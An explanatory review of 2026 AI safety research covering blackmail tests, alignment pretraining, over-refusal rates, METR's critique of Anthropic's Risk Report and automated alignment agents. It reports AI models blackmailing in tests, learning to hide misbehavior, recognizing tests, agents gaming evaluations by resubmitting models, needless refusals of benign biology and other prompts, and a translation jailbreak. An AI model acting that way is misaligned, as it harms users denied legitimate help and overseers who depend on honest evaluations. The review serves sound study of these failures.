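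But training on scenarios that resemble the test did not reduce misbehavior on a separate, broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic had used this training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released to the public. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

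Training worked better with a different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the AI for advice, so the AI was not the one tempted to misbehave. This training matched the best result on the three tests with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it did better on the broader audit. Anthropic graded its own models with its own tests, but it had little reason to invent the failure of its first attempt.

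### Instructions that backfired in Japanese

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), the psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui reported that an attempt to make AI agents safer made them worse. Fukui simulated 1,584 conversations among groups of ten AI agents, which played residents of a facility whose supervisor put them under growing pressure to accept sexual coercion. Some or all of the agents received a short instruction, always in English, to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. Fukui calls the harmful result "alignment backfire". The experiments changed only the agents' instructions and did not retrain any model, so they did not test safety training.

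Fukui scored each conversation with a "collective pathology" index, based on counts of keywords and punctuation:

**Index = private thoughts + sexual language − protective language**

Each term in the index is measured in standard deviations from its average. In 150 conversations with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, instructing all ten agents lowered the index by 1.8 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.8 in Japanese. Fukui's explanation is that protective remarks in Japanese were mostly vague appeals to group harmony, which did nothing to stop the coercion. Such appeals made up about 89% of protective remarks in Japanese, with or without the instruction, and 41% in English.

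But the index is a doubtful measure of harm. When the supervisor demanded intimacy, fully instructed groups refused more often in Japanese (74% of the time) than in English (37%). In a larger experiment with 16 languages, the index rose in eight and fell in eight. The difference between the two groups of languages came entirely from private thoughts, which Fukui counted by looking for text in parentheses or between asterisks. Across the eight languages where the index rose, the average effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

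Fukui also reports that the instruction increased "dissociation", a gap between words and actions, in 15 of the 16 languages. But this second index adds protective language and subtracts sexual language, so agents that followed the instruction would score as more dissociated.

The Japanese reversal did not appear in the two other models Fukui tried, GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model from Alibaba. Those tests used only ten conversations per condition, and the instruction did not reliably increase protective language in either model, so they could have missed a small effect. Fukui's results are weak evidence that safety instructions backfire and no evidence about safety training. There is stronger evidence that safeguards are weaker in some languages. Fukui cites a study in which translating dangerous requests into less common languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time.

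### Whether stories about bad AI make AI bad

Warnings about dangerous AI add to the text that future models learn from. If that text mostly shows AI systems deceiving people, a model might learn to do the same, and the warnings would have contributed to the behavior they warned about. This effect is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four versions of a small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added, such as news articles and story summaries. In one version's documents an AI behaved badly, and in the other's it behaved well. The researchers gave each version 4,174 situations and asked it to choose between a good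 and a bad action. The table shows how often each version chose the bad one.

| Training text | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good AI helped much more than documents about bad AI hurt. Extra bad examples made no difference in situations the documents had not covered. Removing discussion of AI helped, but the filter removed neutral and favorable text as well as warnings, so the result does not show that the warnings caused the harm.

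The model trained on documents about good AI kept its advantage after ordinary post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The version with bad examples throughout pretraining also ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it could recognize the behavior that post-training discouraged. Bad examples added only near the end of pretraining, however, had a lasting harmful effect. These results have limits, since choosing between two written options is far simpler than real work, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once.

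In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers repeated part of the experiment on a larger model similar to o4-mini, which the company released in 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AI, another on the same number about bad AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training, mainly in math and coding. On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less. In more realistic chats and tasks, the copies trained on documents about good and bad AI behaved similarly overall. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad AI did better.

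This is the best evidence that later training removes the effect, but it covers only one kind of document, and OpenAI says it may have used too few. Anthropic got a more lasting result by combining documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow with stories about admirable AI. In one experiment, the combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, on a smaller model, the benefits of the documents about principles lasted through reinforcement learning.

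The two companies' results may be compatible. Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of later training on the same model.

Other research suggests that a model's good behavior can persist even when researchers deliberately train it to give harmful answers. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that after such training, a model previously rewarded for beneficial traits lost 0.08 points on a misalignment test, while a model without that earlier training lost 0.36. However, the second model had received no reinforcement learning at all, so the difference may not have come from rewarding those traits in particular.

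The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has much less influence on a model's values than post-training. It points out that Claude 4 mostly acted like the helpful assistant it was trained to be, not like a villain from science fiction. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about dangerous AI, so it has a stake in whether such writing helps cause misalignment.

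Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that when the model had to act on its own with software tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Pretraining text therefore seems to matter most where safety training has gaps. This justifies filling those gaps and adding better stories about AI, but it is a poor reason to stop publishing warnings.

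### Refusing harmless requests

Safety measures cause deployed models to turn away some legitimate users. Researchers measure this with harmless prompts that sound sensitive. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, used 1,176 such prompts and counted evasive answers as refusals.

The rate at which current AI models fail to answer harmless prompts varies greatly with the subject. Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of OR-Bench-Hard, a particularly difficult set of harmless prompts that look harmful, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). A separate filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so retraining the model would solve only about a quarter of the problem. Most older tests of this kind are now too easy to reveal much about current models.

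Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. On a large mixed set of prompts, software that looked for typical refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, but judging the full answers gave 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal and then helped anyway. For Opus 5, the software undercounted refusals, giving 7.0% instead of 11.5%.

Biology has some of the highest refusal rates. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of 60 times when researchers gave it 12 benign biology research prompts five times each. Twelve prompts are too few for a precise estimate, but a rate that high is unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were chosen. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused less than 1% of the full set of prompts in its standard form. That set also included borderline requests, so a low rate could mean too little caution. Framing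 the same prompts differently raised the Amazon model's rate to 87%.

These rates do not measure how much refusals harm users. A student may lose a minute rewording a question, while a laboratory may have to give up a useful tool. The benefit is equally hard to measure. Suppose that 100 of every million biology requests come from people planning harm, and that a filter stops 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests to stop 90 dangerous ones. That would be well worth it if it prevented even one epidemic, but not if the same information was in any textbook. In the decision rule given earlier, refusals add to H, and a filter that withholds only what people can easily find elsewhere has an r close to zero.

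### How much a passed test is worth

Developers may not notice when a safety test misses a problem, whereas users can see when a model refuses to help them. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affected their behavior in most situations. It based this partly on tests and partly on experience with earlier models. One limitation it listed was that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

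Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they could not check its evidence independently. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

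In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the danger that AI will speed up AI research. With much more access to private data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A correct conclusion that a model is safe can rest on tests that would have missed a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and that a test never raises a false alarm. If the test detects 80% of such tendencies, a pass lowers the chance to about 2%. If it detects only 20%, a pass lowers the chance to about 8%. A developer who has the second test but believes it has the first will estimate the risk at about a quarter of its true level. Penalizing visible signs of misbehavior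 can make this worse, because a model may learn to hide the behavior instead of stopping it.

False assurance backfires if it leads a company to release a dangerous model that it would otherwise have held back. No known catastrophe has happened this way. The METR reviews are good evidence that the tests are weak, but they do not show that this weakness has harmed anyone yet.

The problem could grow as developers hand safety research to AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even AI systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that a new model was safe. The argument applies to research that is hard to check, and AI has already done well on safety problems with clear tests.

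### Fixing known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten alignment failures to work on, including deception, flattery and making up facts. Teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed ways to retrain small open models and tried them out for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten failures. The gains held on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

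The design guarded against several of the harms described above. The agents never saw the test questions, and the evaluator rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. Each method also had to improve scores on several tests at once, because the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean would be zero. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, much as Anthropic had found with blackmail.

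The agents still tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model and hoping for a luckier score. None of those 39 produced a method that the researchers reported. The best AI methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, but the comparison was uneven because only the agents could revise their ideas.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model than the others. Fixing one failure can worsen another, so Sonnet 5 had to address all ten failures together. The researchers also rejected any solution that made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognize tests more often. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

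These results are good evidence that developers can correct known failures without causing the most obvious side effects. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. They also warn that some failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for them, which would leave the agents with nothing to improve.
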